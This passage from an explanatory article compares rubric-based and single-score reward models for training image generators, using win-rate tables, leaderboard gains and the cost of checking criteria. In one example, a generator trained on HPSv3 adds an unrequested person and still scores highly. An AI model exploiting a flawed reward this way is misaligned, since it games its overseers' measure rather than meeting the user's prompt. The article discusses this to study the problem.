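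|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with unwanted additions checked for all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| The same, with unwanted additions checked for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Average of two trained generators | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

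Adding the requested content helped in all four columns, by 2 to 14 points. The check for unwanted additions on strict prompts is harder to assess. With Arena's score, it raised Gemini's ratings by 5.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.4. With PickScore, the gains were 0.4 and 7.4 points. The Gemini gains given in the paper's text, 7.1 and 4.9 points, don't match its table. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Applying the check to every prompt was worse than limiting it to strict ones in every column, though sometimes only slightly.

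The last row shows the result of averaging the weight changes from two training runs, one of which included the check for garbled text and unwanted photographic style. The generators from these runs mostly failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run gave lower results, 64.4% with Arena's score and 56.1% with PickScore.

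These results come from the same 1,000 prompts that Ban and colleagues used to choose each run's best checkpoint. When the same checkpoints were tested on 791 prompts from elsewhere, using Arena's score, the order was similar but the gaps were smaller. Preference alone won 52.7%, the three-part reward 56.3% and the averaged generator 60.1%.

Visitors to Arena's leaderboard then judged the finished generators. FLUX.2's score rose from 1133 to 1202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with its original version. Ideogram 4, trained with an extra reward for correct lettering and without the averaging, rose from 1204 to about 1224, which corresponds to roughly 53%. The margins are about ±13 points, so FLUX.2's gain is clear and Ideogram's is much less certain. This is the strongest human evidence for any of these combined rewards. But Ban and colleagues didn't put the preference-only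 generators on the leaderboard, so the evidence that the checklists made the difference still comes from Gemini and GPT-5.4.

### One number again

VisionReward, AutoRubric-T2I and the Arena reward all add their parts into one total before a generator trains on it, so a high score for beauty can still make up for a missing object. There are alternatives to a sum. VisionReward also has a rule for pairs under which a gain on one dimension can't offset a loss on another, and Ban and colleagues switch a criterion off when it doesn't suit the prompt. Kao and colleagues suggest using the separate rule scores directly in training, but so far they only use the total.

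The weights also depend on the old data more than they appear to. VisionReward and AutoRubric-T2I both fit them to pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, so they inherit the priorities in the annotation guides and the same way of averaging over people. If voters cared more about polish than about horns, the weights will favour polish too. However, a model with 20 or 61 weights has far fewer ways to fit an accidental pattern. It can reward saturated colours only if some rule or question responds to them, and anyone can inspect the weight on that rule or question.

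No list of criteria is complete. AutoRubric-T2I uses its errors to find missing rules, but it can add only rules that Gemini can put into words and Qwen can check. When Ban and colleagues rewarded only requested content, the images lost detail that no question covered. An overall preference score is useful here because it responds to qualities that nobody listed.

A written reason can sound convincing even if it didn't affect the score. *RationalRewards* (2026) has the model write a critique before scoring. If the critique mentions missing horns, the low score could still have come from the blur, and the model could have mentioned the horns because critiques usually mention such things. One could test this by swapping in the critique of a different image and checking whether the score changes. Z-Reward's student loses only one percentage point without writing anything, so an accurate score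 doesn't require a written reason at the time of scoring. VisionReward's total doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated only from the answers, but why CogVLM2 answered "no" to a particular question is as hard to explain as an ImageReward score.

Rubrics can also require much more computation. AutoRubric-T2I checks 20 rules per image, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a scalar model built on a vision-language model and about 3,400 times as much as one built on CLIP. With 24 images per prompt, it makes 480 checks, while a pairwise judge could compare every pair once in 276 comparisons. One way to reduce the computation needed for scoring is to do the reasoning during training, as Z-Reward does with its student model.

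### What the parts are good for

Separate scores make it easier to find out what went wrong. When Xu and colleagues trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's choices, the checklist showed which aspects of the images had shifted, and that the winning images in the dataset already leaned the same way on several of them. In a single example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Under the separate rules, the image scored well for visual quality and badly for prompt details and structure.

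Separate criteria also make it easier to change how much each one counts. Kao and colleagues expect their weights to fit some prompts poorly, such as those for posters with a lot of lettering. For these, they propose keeping the rules and refitting only the 20 weights on a small sample of choices about such images. The original fit used 256 pairs and took under a second per round on an ordinary processor, whereas in HPSv3 the balance between criteria is spread over seven billion weights.
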